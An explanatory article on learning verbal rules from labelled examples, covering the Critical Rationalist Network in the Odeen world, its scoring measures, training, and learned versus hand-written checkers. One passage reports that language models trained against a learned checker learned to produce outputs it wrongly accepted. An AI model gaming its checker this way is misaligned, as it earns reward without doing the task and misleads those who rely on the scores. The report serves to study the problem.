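# Finding a rule in words by proposing candidates, checking each against known examples, and answering "unknown" when none fits

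## The task: state the rule behind a few labelled examples

A solver gets a few examples, each labelled yes or no according to an unknown rule. It must work out the rule, state it in words, and use it to label new examples. This problem is old in machine learning and much older in philosophy, where it is called induction.

One procedure for doing this uses a generator and a checker. The generator takes the labelled examples and proposes candidate rules, each written as a sentence. For each candidate, the checker predicts the label of every known example and counts the correct predictions. The system returns the best candidate, or "unknown" if none passes. In the most fully developed version, the Critical Rationalist Network (CRN), both parts are neural networks trained on earlier puzzles of the same kind. In *Explanatory Learning*, Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022) built the CRN and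 tested it in Odeen, a small artificial world of coloured shapes.

### The Odeen world

An example in Odeen is a row of six places. Each place holds one of seven things: nothing, a red square, a blue square, or one of four pyramids (red or blue, pointing up or down). That makes 7⁶ = 117,649 possible rows. Rows that satisfy a secret rule carry a green tag, and the rest carry a red one. In one sample game, the rule is "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid". "At least one red square" is a reasonable first guess, but it fails because one of the green rows has no red square.

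The rules come from a small grammar. An object description names a colour, a shape, or both. With two colours and four shape terms ("block", meaning a square, "pyramid", "pyramid pointing up" and "pyramid pointing down"), there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 descriptions. A quantity is either "zero" or one of "at least", "exactly" and "at most" followed by 1 or 2, which gives seven quantities. A quantity plus an object description makes a rule, such as "exactly 1 red block", so there are 7 × 14 = 98 rules of this kind. Joining two of them with "and" or "or" gives 98 × 2 × 98 = 19,208 more. The remaining rules relate two objects through a term like "touching", "surrounded by" or "at the right of". Norelli and colleagues report 24,794 rules in total, which leaves 5,488 of this last kind, the number that four relation terms would produce (98 × 4 × 14).

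That figure counts sentences, and different sentences can mean the same thing. Swapping the two halves of an "and" rule doesn't change the meaning, and neither does joining a rule to itself. Removing these duplicates leaves at most 15,092 distinct meanings. The actual number is lower, because "at least 1 red and at most 1 red" means the same as "exactly 1 red", and because some sentences, like "zero red or at least 1 red", are true of every row.

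Odeen is a simplified version of Zendo, a board game by Kory Heath that first appeared in 2001. Under Looney Labs' rules for *Zendo*, a moderator picks a secret rule and builds two structures out of coloured pieces, one that follows the rule and one that does not. Players take turns building new structures, and the moderator marks whether each one follows the rule. To guess, a player states a rule, and the moderator tries to disprove it by building a structure on which the guess and the secret rule disagree. If the moderator cannot, the player wins, even if the guess is worded differently from the secret rule. For example, a player who guesses "only red and/or blue pieces" can win when the secret rule is "zero yellow pieces".

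Like Zendo, Odeen has a secret rule, but the solver gets a fixed set of labelled rows and cannot experiment by asking about others. Norelli and colleagues list this as a limitation of their setup. It matters because choosing what to build next is a large part of the skill in Zendo.

### The setup in symbols

Write U for the set of all 117,649 rows. A phenomenon is a subset P of U: the rows that some secret rule tags green. A rule r is a string of symbols. The checker is a function C that takes a rule r and a row x and returns 1 or 0. A rule r explains P if

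C(r, x) = 1 for every x in P, and C(r, x) = 0 for every other x in U.

Two rules are equivalent if the checker C returns the same value for both on every row. A language is a set of strings together with a checker, which gives the strings their meaning. Without C, "red" is just a token, and a solver cannot use the sentence "zero red".

This lets us separate two situations that are easy to confuse. In what Norelli and colleagues call the communication problem, the solver has the rule for a new phenomenon but does not understand the language it is written in. It also has a collection of other rules in the same language, each paired with rows labelled according to that rule. The solver has to build its own estimate of C from these examples before it can apply the new rule.

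In the scientist problem, the solver has the same collection of other rules and rows, plus a few labelled rows of the new phenomenon, but it is not given the phenomenon's rule. It still has to estimate C, and it must then use that estimate to find a rule before it can label anything new. The setup guarantees that some string in the language explains the phenomenon and that the known examples form a separating set, meaning they rule out every expressible rule except the true one and its equivalents. Problems outside a toy world seldom come with either guarantee.

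*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2024), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, compares the collection of solved games to a science book written in hieroglyphs. Each entry pairs an unreadable rule with the rows it describes. A reader could compare entries, notice which sign recurs when red shapes matter, and in time learn to write new entries. A human player can play Odeen from the first game, but only because the rules are in English and the player already knows what "at least" and "touching" mean.

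In the main experiments, the solver starts with 1,438 solved games (500 in a harder variant), each with its rule and between 100 and 10,000 labelled rows. It then gets 1,132 new games, each with no rule and only 32 labelled rows, which is fewer than three rows in every ten thousand. Reusing an old rule does not help, because no rule in the new games is equivalent to any rule in the solved ones. In 72 of the new games, the rule contains the phrase "exactly 2", which never appears in the solved games, although "exactly 1", "at least 2" and "at most 2" do.

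### Three measures of success

To show that it has found the rule, the solver labels 1,176 new rows per game, about 1% of the universe. Norelli and colleagues took this idea from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that you know a secret without revealing it. Their practical reason for asking for labels instead of the rule is that the same rule can be worded in many ways. If the rule is "exactly one pyramid pointing up", the answer "at least one pyramid pointing up and at most one pyramid pointing up" should count as correct, but a word-by-word comparison would mark it wrong. Asking for labels also lets models that produce no text take part.

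The simplest measure is tagging accuracy, the share of new rows that the solver labels correctly, averaged over games. It is also the most misleading of the three. Suppose rule A is the true one and rule B agrees with it on 99% of rows. A solver that settles on B and applies it without error gets a tagging accuracy of 99% even though it has the wrong rule.

The Nearest Rule Score (NRS) detects this. The solver's 1,176 labels are written as a string of ones and zeros, as are the labels that each rule in the grammar would give. The distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. The solver wins a game if its string is closer to the true rule's string than to that of any rule with different labels, and the NRS is the share of games it wins. In the example, the solver's string is at distance 0 from B's and about 12 from A's, so it loses the game. If it made the same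 kind of mistake in every game, its tagging accuracy would be 99% and its NRS would be zero.

In one Odeen game, the true rule is "exactly 1 pyramid pointing up touching red pyramid pointing down". The CRN answered "exactly 1 red pyramid pointing down touching pyramid pointing up". The rules sound the same, but they differ on a row where a red downward pyramid sits between two upward ones. This row breaks the true rule because two upward pyramids touch a red downward one. It satisfies the CRN's rule because only one red downward pyramid touches an upward one. The CRN's rule was right on 95% of the new rows, but the CRN lost the game.

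Tagging accuracy is also high because many rules are lopsided. The rule "at most 1 blue pyramid pointing up" is true of 79% of all rows, so a solver that ignores the examples and tags every row green would score about 79% on it. This leaves a narrow range in which systems can differ. The three systems in the 2022 comparison ranged from 0.898 to 0.980 on tagging accuracy, but from 0.156 to 0.777 on NRS.

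The number of errors NRS allows depends on how many rules are similar to the true one. One of the rival models won the "at most 1 blue pyramid pointing up" game with 92% of its labels correct but lost another game with 93%.

A newer paper, *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), also shows that labelling well doesn't guarantee knowing the rule. It includes the experiments that Odeen left out. AI agents and human players look at rendered three-dimensional scenes, build new ones, predict their labels and eventually guess the rule. The agent with the best predictions got 80.7% of labels right but won only 15.7% of its games. Human players, on a subset of six games, got 53.9% of labels right, barely better than chance, but won 73.3%. Some of that contrast probably comes from the design, since a player who builds informative scenes is choosing scenes whose labels are hard to predict.

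Rule equivalence accuracy is the only one of the three measures that evaluates the sentence itself. The fixed program that produced the labels in Odeen applies the solver's rule and the true rule to all 117,649 rows, and the answer counts only if every label matches. This is stricter than NRS in two ways. First, NRS uses only 1% of the rows, and two rules that differ on just 118 rows overall have roughly a three in ten chance of agreeing on a random 1%. Second, the fixed program needs a grammatical sentence. It cannot parse "Exactly one pointing up" because the word "pyramid" is missing, even though only pyramids can point in Odeen. A system that wrote this and labelled the rows sensibly would still succeed under NRS.

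### The alternatives

Norelli and colleagues compare the CRN with two end-to-end models, networks that predict labels directly from examples without using a stated rule as an intermediate step. The first, which they call the "radical empiricist", takes the 32 labelled rows and one new row and outputs a label for the new row. It does not use the rules in the solved games.

The second, the "conscious empiricist", is trained to label rows and, through an extra output, to write out the rule. Practice in predicting the rule is meant to improve the labels as well. But the labels do not depend on the rule it writes, so reading that rule explains very little about why a row got its label. In one game this model wrote the true rule word for word and still mislabelled 2% of the new rows, which could not have happened if it had been applying the rule correctly. In another it wrote the ungrammatical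 rule "exactly 1 blue pyramid touching block block" and won on NRS with 97% of its labels right.

Two older research traditions do produce explicit rules, but the CRN differs from both in who supplies the checker. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) defines the first, inductive logic programming, as a search for a set of logical rules that generalises the examples, which are themselves written as logic programs. Zendo is a natural test for this approach. One Zendo rule in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) picks out the structures that contain a small blue piece touching something red. In logic notation, the rule is a list of conditions such as `contact(C,D)`, which means that piece C touches piece D.

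Before a learner can find such a rule, someone has to decide that "piece", "size" and "contact" are the terms that matter and describe every structure in those terms. In 2022, Norelli and colleagues could still call this a job for a human. The 2025 work uses a language model for part of that job, choosing the terms a rule may use, so that part of the contrast is now weaker.

Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that fit given examples, can start from raw data. A person writes the interpreter that runs these programs, so their symbols make sense to the designer, but the system that produced them has no way of its own to connect them to the data. In a CRN, the checker learns that connection from solved games.

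The main advantage of a hand-written checker is that it does not make mistakes about what a rule means. The strongest player in *Playing ZendoWorld* was a program synthesis system with a hand-written rule language and a vision model trained on the game's own scenes. It won 92.1% of its games, and its failures included the one game whose rule its language could not express. When someone can write the checker, writing it is hard to improve on. The case for learning a checker is stronger when nobody knows how to write one, as with rules in loose everyday English. Odeen can give only weak evidence of how that would go, because a hand-written program produced all of its labels.

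The motive for building the CRN this way was philosophical, and its name refers to critical rationalism, Karl Popper's account of how knowledge grows. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) argued that scientists guess at theories ("Without waiting for premises we jump to conclusions") rather than derive them from observations, and that observation then eliminates the guesses that conflict with it. The CRN likewise generates each guess before testing it, and it keeps or rejects the guess whole instead of editing the sentence to fit an example that contradicts it. An end-to-end model's only hypothesis, by contrast, is its millions of weights, which training adjusts slightly with every batch of examples.

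The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry explains that in logic one genuine counterexample refutes a universal law, but Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough, because the observation may be wrong. Odeen has the same problem because its checker is learned. When a candidate rule misses one row out of 32, either the rule is false or the checker has applied it incorrectly.

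## Training the generator and the checker

The CRN's two networks train separately on the same solved games. The generator learns to produce the rule from labelled rows, and the checker learns to predict one row's label from the rule.

### The two objectives

Call the rule of solved game i rᵢ and its labelled rows Dᵢ. At each training step, the program draws a random set Sᵢ of 32 labelled rows from Dᵢ and adjusts the generator's weights so that the string rᵢ becomes more probable when the input is Sᵢ. Over all games, Norelli and colleagues train the generator G to maximise

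Σᵢ log G(rᵢ | Sᵢ).

The generator writes a rule one word at a time. The probability of "exactly 1 red block" is therefore the probability of starting with "exactly", times the probability of continuing with "1", and so on. Only the recorded wording counts as correct in training, so the generator is penalised if it gives a higher probability to "at least 1 red block and at most 1 red block", even though the two wordings mean the same thing.

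The checker Ĉ is an estimate of the true checker C. Its objective is to maximise

Σᵢ Σₓ log Ĉ(yᵢ(x) | rᵢ, x),

where x runs over the rows in Dᵢ and yᵢ(x) is the label of row x in game i. This is ordinary yes-or-no classification with a sentence as an extra input. With 1,438 rules and 1,000 rows per rule, the checker has about 1.4 million examples to learn from, while the generator has only 1,438 strings to learn to write.

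The random draws make up for some of that shortage. There are about 10⁶⁰ ways to pick 32 rows out of 1,000, so the generator almost never gets the same set twice and cannot memorise which set goes with which rule. Random sets are also less informative than the 32-row separating sets in the new games, so a random set may fit several rules. Over many draws, the generator does best by spreading its probability over the rules that fit, which is useful later, when it has to supply a varied list of candidates.

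The two networks train separately. The generator gets no signal about whether its rule would have passed the checker, and the checker trains only on true rules, not on the generator's attempts. The drawback is that the checker later has to score sentences unlike any in its training data. The benefit is that the checker's use of each word depends only on true rules and correct labels. If the two networks trained together for accurate labels alone, they could develop a private code in which "red" meant something else.

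A generator that learns from a checker's verdicts can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), language models learned mathematics by trial and error, with a checker deciding which answers earned a reward. Some models learned to produce patterns that were wrongly accepted by a checker that was itself a trained model. Checkers with extra training for the job scored better on tests beforehand but were easier to exploit.

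Joint training is safer when the checker is a fixed formula. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, trains a generator on labeled examples without giving it any rules to copy. Its rules combine yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not", and hand-written arithmetic evaluates them. "a and b" becomes a × b, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, "and" gives 0.72 and "or" gives 0.98. Because these formulas are smooth, the training program can trace an error in a predicted label back to the generator's weights and correct them. However, someone must supply the formulas, and the rules must stay within simple logic. Errors can't be traced through an English sentence in the same way, because replacing one word with another is not a smooth change.

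### Inside the networks

Both networks are transformers. A transformer represents each item of a sequence as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and updates each embedding over several layers using information from the other items. An encoder processes a complete input, while a decoder writes an output item by item, and each new item can draw only on what comes before it. Every component of the CRN has four layers, and each layer has eight attention heads, which compute how much one item draws on another.

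The generator has a board encoder and a rule decoder. The board encoder takes one embedding of 256 numbers for each of the 32 labelled rows. It gets no information about the order of the rows, because their order doesn't affect the rule. The rule decoder writes the rule as a sentence, using word embeddings of 128 numbers that also encode each word's position.

The checker processes the sentence with a rule encoder, which is built like the rule decoder except that each word can also draw on the words after it. A second component takes the row as six embeddings, one per place, with their positions marked because a rule like "at the right of" depends on position. It adds one extra embedding to the row and computes the label from that embedding's final state. The checker uses 128 numbers per embedding, while the generator uses 256. Norelli puts the whole CRN at about six million adjustable weights,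 far fewer than a general-purpose language model has.

Training uses conventional settings, with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0003, batches of 512, and dropout of 0.1, which switches off a random tenth of the units at each step. Training stops early if the model begins to overfit.

### More rules or more rows?

Norelli and colleagues trained the system in six regimes, with 500 or 1,438 rules and with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 rows per rule. The training program makes more passes over smaller datasets, from 2 passes for 1,438 rules with 10,000 rows each to 576 passes for 500 rules with 100 rows each. Without early stopping, every regime uses between 28 and 30 million labelled rows, counting repeats, so the regimes differ in the variety of the data and hardly at all in the amount of training.

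With 1,438 rules, the CRN's Nearest Rule Score (NRS) was 0.813 with 10,000 rows per rule, 0.777 with 1,000 and 0.402 with 100. With 500 rules, the scores were 0.354, 0.319 and 0.109.

The number of rules matters more than the total number of rows. Training on 500 rules with 10,000 labelled rows each, or 5 million rows, gave a score of 0.354. Training on 1,438 rules with 100 rows each, or 143,800 rows, gave 0.402 with about one thirty-fifth as much data. This makes sense given that every new game has a rule that does not occur in training, and thousands of rows for one rule add little about how words combine in other rules. Anyone collecting data for a system like this should probably collect more rules before collecting more examples of each.

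The CRN also needs less data than the end-to-end models. With 100 rows per rule it scored 0.402, while the "conscious empiricist", the end-to-end model that also writes out a rule, scored 0.352 with 10,000. Norelli's thesis reports that the conscious empiricist needed 5,000 rows per rule to match the NRS of 21% that the CRN achieved with 50. That may overstate the gap, because a table in the same thesis gives the conscious empiricist 22.5% with 1,000 rows, which would make the difference twentyfold instead of a hundredfold. The advantage disappears with the smallest training set, 500 rules with 100 rows each, where the "radical empiricist", which never sees a rule, scored slightly higher than the CRN (0.117 against 0.109).

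Norelli and colleagues deliberately left "exactly 2" out of the solved games. They also removed every rule of the form "at least 2 X and at most 2 X", which means the same thing. To solve a game with "exactly 2", the system therefore had to combine two familiar words for the first time.

With 1,438 rules and 1,000 rows per rule, the CRN solved 40% of the 72 games of this kind, compared with its score of 77.7% over all games. The end-to-end models solved 4% and 0%. So the CRN can combine familiar words in a new way, but much less reliably than it handles familiar combinations.

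The shortfall more likely came from the generator than the checker. Given the true rule, the checker's accuracy in this regime was 1.000 to three decimal places. If that figure covers all 1,132 new games, the checker mislabelled fewer than 1% of the rows in the "exactly 2" games, even if all its errors fell there. More likely, the generator rarely wrote word pairs it had never seen.

### Where the design came from

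The pairing of a generator with a checker predates the CRN. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) studied few-shot learning, in which a system learns a new task from a handful of examples. A conventional system adapts to each task by finding a suitable list of numbers, but Andreas and colleagues used a sentence instead.

Their "interpretation model" f does the checker's job. Training finds the weights η that minimise the total error L over all training tasks i and their examples j, given a description wᵢ of each task:

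minimise over η: Σᵢⱼ L(f(xᵢⱼ; η, wᵢ), yᵢⱼ).

For a new task nobody supplies a description. The weights now stay fixed, and the system searches for the sentence w with the smallest error on the new examples:

minimise over w: Σⱼ L(f(xⱼ; η, w), yⱼ).

There are far too many sentences to try them all, and no gradual path leads from one to the next. Andreas and colleagues therefore trained a "proposal model" q, with weights λ, to predict descriptions from examples:

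maximise over λ: Σᵢ log q(wᵢ | xᵢ₁, yᵢ₁, …, xᵢₙ, yᵢₙ; λ).

The system draws a fixed number of sentences from q, keeps the one with the smallest error under f, and uses it on new inputs. If L counts wrong labels, the sentence with the smallest error has the highest hit rate, and this is the CRN's procedure.

In the image experiment, the system saw four pictures of one concept, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and had to decide whether a fifth picture showed it too. Guessing would be right half the time. The system was right 70% of the time, against 64% for a meta-learning baseline, which compares the fifth picture with an average of the other four. When the researchers supplied the true description, accuracy rose to 78%.

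The system scored 30 points below perfect, and giving it the correct description recovered only 8 of them. The other 22 remained because the interpretation model often misjudged a picture even with that description. The generated descriptions were also poor and seldom matched the true one, although they often named the right shapes.

The string-editing experiment used descriptions written by people. The system saw five words before and after the same edit and had to apply that edit to a sixth. It got 76% of the answers exactly right, compared with 62% for meta-learning. On a separate set of tasks used during development, it did better with its own descriptions (80%) than with the human ones (75%), partly because some people had written things like "I have no idea".

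Andreas and colleagues also tried using language only during training. They trained the meta-learning baseline to write descriptions as a side task, but did not have it write them for new tasks. This did not improve results on either test, which they took as evidence that a system benefits from basing its decisions on a sentence.

Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, disagreed. In their view, that baseline failed because it used separate networks for the example pictures and the new picture, and only the network for the examples learned from language. They used one network for both and trained it on

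L = L(labels) + λ · L(descriptions),

where λ now sets the weight of the description task. After training, they discarded the component that writes descriptions. New pictures then go through a single network, with no sentence in between.

On the same kind of image task, this model scored 67.3%, the 2017 design 66.6%, and a baseline without language 60.6%. The difference between the two models that used language is within the margin of error. All these scores come from a new implementation that scored 3 to 4 points below the 2017 results, so they are comparable only with one another. Another task was to sort new photographs of birds into five species after seeing one picture of each. The new model scored 61.2%, the 2017 design 54.0%, and the baseline without language 58.0%. Relying on a generated sentence lowered accuracy on this task. The generator had few descriptions to learn from, and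 some of its sentences gave a bird the wrong colour or beak.

So a gain in label accuracy from language doesn't show that a system needs to state a rule. But this result doesn't carry over to Odeen. The conscious empiricist, a model of the kind that Mu and colleagues favour, solved 22.5% of the new games, against the CRN's 77.7%. One probable reason is that word order matters more in Odeen. When Mu and colleagues shuffled the words in the descriptions of the shape pictures, their model did about as well as before, so a list of the shapes and colours was apparently enough. In Odeen, swapping the phrases on either side of "touching" can change the rule. The scoring also differs, because a near miss scores no better than a wild guess under NRS, while the image experiments scored labels individually.

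### Why the checker must be the better of the two

A weak generator and a weak checker cause different kinds of damage. If the generator fails to propose the right rule in 200 games out of 1,000, a system with a reliable checker can answer "unknown" in those 200 instead of giving a wrong answer. A weak checker can cause errors in any of the 1,000 games. It may reject the right rule, pass a wrong one, or mislabel new rows even after the system has chosen the right rule.

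A system can compensate for a weak generator by asking it for more candidates, but if the checker is weak, the extra candidates give more wrong rules a chance to pass by luck. The checker's task is easier, though, because it has to apply a rule to one row, while the generator has to find a rule that accounts for 32.

Work on language models also suggests that a good checker can make up for a weaker generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models generate 64 answers to each of several thousand problems and then judge one another's answers without an answer key. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the performance gap between the smaller generator, Gemma2-9B, and the larger one, Gemma2-27B, shrank by 75.7%.

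Zhou and colleagues also found that the mistakes of strong generators are harder to catch. Their checkers judged whole chains of reasoning, which is a less clearly defined task than applying a rule to a row, but something similar should happen in Odeen. As the generator improves, its wrong rules should fail on fewer of the known examples, so the checker has to be more accurate to catch them. One of the CRN's wrong answers, for example, agreed with the true rule on 95% of the new rows. At that rate, one would expect it to fail on only one or two of 32 examples, and the checker would accept it if it misjudged those.

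### A learned checker or a hand-written one

The hand-written program that produced Odeen's labels can also serve as the checker, so it can be compared directly with a learned one. Norelli and colleagues ran the CRN with each checker in all six regimes. The last column gives the learned checker's accuracy when it has the true rule.

| Rules | Rows per rule | NRS, learned checker | NRS, hand-written checker | Accuracy of learned checker |
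|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,438 | 10,000 | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.997 |
| 1,438 | 1,000 | 0.777 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| 1,438 | 100 | 0.402 | 0.406 | 0.987 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.354 | 0.377 | 0.923 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.319 | 0.336 | 0.924 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.920 |

The learned checker beat the hand-written one in the two richest regimes, even though the hand-written checker defines what the rules mean. With 1,438 rules and 1,000 rows per rule, the learned checker scored 0.777 and the hand-written one 0.754, a difference of 26 games out of 1,132.

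This happens because the generator sometimes writes ungrammatical sentences. For example, it proposed "at least one pointing up", which the hand-written program cannot parse without the word "pyramid". The learned checker labelled rows as if the missing word were there. It also handled "exactly one red block touching pyramid blue", where two words are swapped, and correctly applied "at least one two pyramid pointing up and exactly one red pyramid" by ignoring the first "one".

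The difference between two of the CRN's scores roughly indicates how often this happens. With its learned checker, the CRN labelled new rows well enough to win 77.7% of games, but its sentence was equivalent to the true rule in only 73.7%, according to a check by the hand-written program. Norelli and colleagues attribute this gap of some 45 games to the same kind of faulty sentence. The hand-written checker's score, 75.4%, lies between these figures, probably because the generator had sometimes proposed a grammatical version as well.

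When the learned checker is less accurate, its errors outweigh this advantage. With 500 rules it was right on about 92% of rows, and the hand-written checker scored higher, at 0.336 to 0.319 with 1,000 rows per rule and 0.377 to 0.354 with 10,000. In the poorest regime the learned checker scored higher, at 0.109 to 0.101, but the difference is only about nine games. None of the gaps in the table is large, and Norelli and colleagues give no margins of error, so the ungrammatical examples are stronger evidence for the explanation than the scores.

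A checker that is given the true rule and still reaches only 92% accuracy is misapplying many rules. In the 500-rule regimes, the radical empiricist labelled 86% to 88% of rows correctly without any rule, so having the true rule adds only about five points.

The table also shows that the checker's accuracy depends almost entirely on the number of rules. With 500 rules, a hundred times more rows raised it by 0.3 points, while going to 1,438 rules raised it by about seven. The generator depends on both the number of rules and the number of rows per rule. The hand-written checker makes no errors about meaning, so its column comes close to measuring the generator alone. In that column, the score falls from 0.754 to 0.406 when the rows per rule drop from 1,000 to 100. Replacing the learned checker with the hand-written one changed the NRS by at most 2.3 points in every regime, so the generator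 limited the CRN's performance in Odeen.

Tolerance for bad grammar helps with labelling but makes the explanation worse. Someone who reads "at least one two pyramid pointing up" cannot tell whether it means one pyramid or two without seeing how the checker applies it. The advantage also depends partly on the generator. A decoder restricted to words allowed by the grammar would never produce such a sentence, so the hand-written checker would not be at a disadvantage.

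The 2017 string-editing experiment favoured the hand-written program much more clearly. Andreas and colleagues trained a version of their system on regular expressions, a formal notation for text patterns, instead of English. This version solved 76% of the development tasks with a learned interpretation model and 90% with the standard program for executing regular expressions. They concluded that when a complete and accurate program exists, "there is no reason not to use it".

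The same trade-off also appears in checking language models' mathematical answers. Comparing an answer with a reference solution is simpler than applying a rule, but hand-written checkers again fail when a correct answer comes in an unexpected form. Huang and colleagues found that when such a checker accepts an answer, it is right more than 99% of the time, but that it rejects about 14% of correct answers, often because of their form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". *TinyV* (2025) traces most of these false rejections to ordinary language in the answer or the reference. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), which covers many subjects besides mathematics, a hand-written checker accepted only 22.2% of the answers that a strong language model had judged correct, while a trained checker accepted 78.7%.

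Learned checkers tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reached this conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. On one set of mathematics problems, a hand-written checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, including one trained model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

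Huang and colleagues got better results by combining the two. They run the hand-written checker first, then use a language model to recheck only the rejected answers. This recovered about three more correct answers in every hundred, and the combined checker was still right more than 98% of the time when it accepted an answer. A system for Odeen could similarly use the hand-written program on every sentence it can process and the learned checker on the rest. Where nobody has written such a program, a language model can now try to write one for each rule.

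### Testing the checker alone

Builders of such a system should test the checker without the generator before relying on any hit rate. They can do this by giving the checker true rules that it did not see in training, along with labelled rows, and counting its errors. The code that Norelli and colleagues released has a separate script for evaluating the checker.

It is important to hold out whole rules from training, together with any rewordings of them. New rows for an old rule are a much easier test, because the checker may have learned that rule as a unit without learning what its words mean. Accuracy should also be broken down by rule and by phrase, since a checker that misreads every rule containing "surrounded by" but handles all others perfectly may still have a high average. Because many rules are true of most rows, it helps to count errors on green and red rows separately and to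 compare accuracy with that of a constant guess.

A checker needs this test even if it was trained specifically to compare answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), two checkers with such training gave the correct verdict less than 90% of the time, mostly because they rejected right answers. A small general-purpose model without that training gave the correct verdict 92% of the time.

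Testing the checker only on true rules is not enough, because most of the sentences it has to score are wrong and some are garbled. A second test should use a sample of the generator's own candidates, labeled by a hand-written program or by people. This matters most for a system that picks the best of many candidates, since the winner may have won because of the checker's mistakes. If the checker is right on 92% of rows, the true rule would score about 29 out of 32 on average, and a wrong rule could score higher.

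## Scoring candidates and choosing one

When training ends, the weights of both networks stay fixed. Solving a new game is then a search through sentences:

1. Feed the known examples to the generator and let it write t candidate rules.
2. For each candidate, run the checker on every known example to get a predicted label.
3. Count the hits, meaning the examples whose predicted label matches the true one. Dividing by the number of known examples gives the hit rate.
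4. Keep the candidate with the highest hit rate.
5. Run the checker with that rule on each new example, and return the predicted labels together with the rule.

In symbols, step 4 picks the candidate r that maximises

Σₓ [Ĉ(r, x) = y(x)],

where x runs over the known examples, y(x) is the true label, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. Step 4 always returns something, even if the best candidate misses some examples. Under the strict policy, the system would answer "unknown" in that case.

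Norelli and colleagues set t to 300 and generate the candidates by beam search, which extends many partial sentences in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones at each word. This ranks the candidates by the generator's probabilities, but the hit rate overrides that ranking, so a candidate ranked 250th is chosen if it has more hits than every other.

In the 2017 string-editing experiment by Andreas and colleagues, scoring the candidates accounted for the system's whole advantage over the meta-learning baseline on the development tasks. The system solved 66% of these tasks, the same as the baseline, when it used only the generator's first choice of sentence, and 80% when the checker picked the best of 100 sentences.

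### An example by hand

This example game has eight known rows, leaving out empty places and the direction pyramids point. The abbreviations rp and bp stand for a red and a blue pyramid, and rb and bb for a red and a blue block. In this example, the generator proposes three rules and the checker applies them without error.

| Row | Contents | True label | "Exactly 1 red pyramid" | "At least 1 red pyramid" | "At least 1 pyramid" |
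|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rp bb | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | rp rp bb | no | no | yes (miss) | yes (miss) |
| 3 | bp rb | no | no | no | yes (miss) |
| 4 | rb rp | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | bb | no | no | no | no |
| 6 | rp bp | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | rb rb | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | bp rp rb | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hits | | | 8/8 | 7/8 | 6/8 |

The system returns "exactly 1 red pyramid". If a new row holds two red pyramids and a blue one, the system labels it "no", whereas either of the other rules would give "yes". The top two candidates differ only on row 2, and without that row they would tie.

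### Counting hits or summing probabilities

The checker computes a probability for each label, but a count of hits reflects only whether the correct label's probability was above one half. Andreas and colleagues use the probabilities themselves. Their loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the checker gives the correct answer, and they choose the candidate with the smallest total loss.

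The two methods can select different rules. Suppose the checker gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on seven rows and 0.4 on the eighth under rule A, and 0.6 on all eight under rule B. B has eight hits to A's seven, so counting selects B. The total loss is 0.99 for A and 4.09 for B, so summing selects A. If the probability on A's eighth row were 0.001 instead of 0.4, A's loss would rise to 6.98 and summing would also select B.

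Summing helps most when there are few known examples. In the 2017 image task there were four, so the ten candidates could have only five different counts, and ties were unavoidable. But summing depends more on the checker's confidence, which may be unreliable on the odd sentences that a generator writes. A single row at 0.001 lowers a candidate's score as much as thirteen rows at 0.6, whereas with counting a candidate can lose at most one hit per row. With 32 rows and a checker that is almost always right, as in the main Odeen experiment, summing probably adds little.

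### Breaking ties

In the eight-row game, "exactly 1 red pyramid or at least 2 blue blocks" would also score 8/8, because no known row has two blue blocks. The two rules give different answers for a new row that holds only two blue blocks, so the system needs a way to choose between them.

Inductive logic programming systems usually take the shorter rule. The system in *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) first minimises the number of misclassified examples and then the length of the rule. In *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles*, Liu and Cropper (2025) compared this criterion with one that minimises the sum of errors and length. The sum is a form of minimum description length, which favours the rule that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and its exceptions. In the example, with "at least" counted as one word, the candidates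 compare as follows.

| Candidate | Errors | Length | Errors + length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 red pyramid | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Exactly 1 red pyramid or at least 2 blue blocks | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| At least 1 red pyramid | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| At least 1 pyramid | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Both criteria choose the same winner, but the long rule ranks second when errors are compared before length and last when the two are added. If the labels and the checker are reliable, a single error is enough to reject a rule, and length should only break ties. If they aren't, a long rule can win by fitting a mistake, and using the sum guards against that. Over Liu and Cropper's 37 tasks, which include real drug-design data and a task with deliberately noisy examples, accuracy averaged 85% with the sum and 78% with errors compared first, although the margins of error overlap. How heavily to weigh length against errors is a judgement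 call, however. Counting each extra word as one error is harsh on long rules when there are only eight examples.

In Odeen, the known rows form a separating set, so if the checker makes no mistakes, all candidates that score 32/32 mean the same thing and breaking a tie between them changes only the wording. In one game the true rule was "at most 1 blue pyramid pointing up", and the CRN returned "zero blue or at most 1 blue pyramid pointing up". The words "zero blue or" are redundant because a row with no blue has no blue pyramids. Every new label was correct, but preferring short rules would have given a cleaner explanation if the shorter version was also among the candidates.

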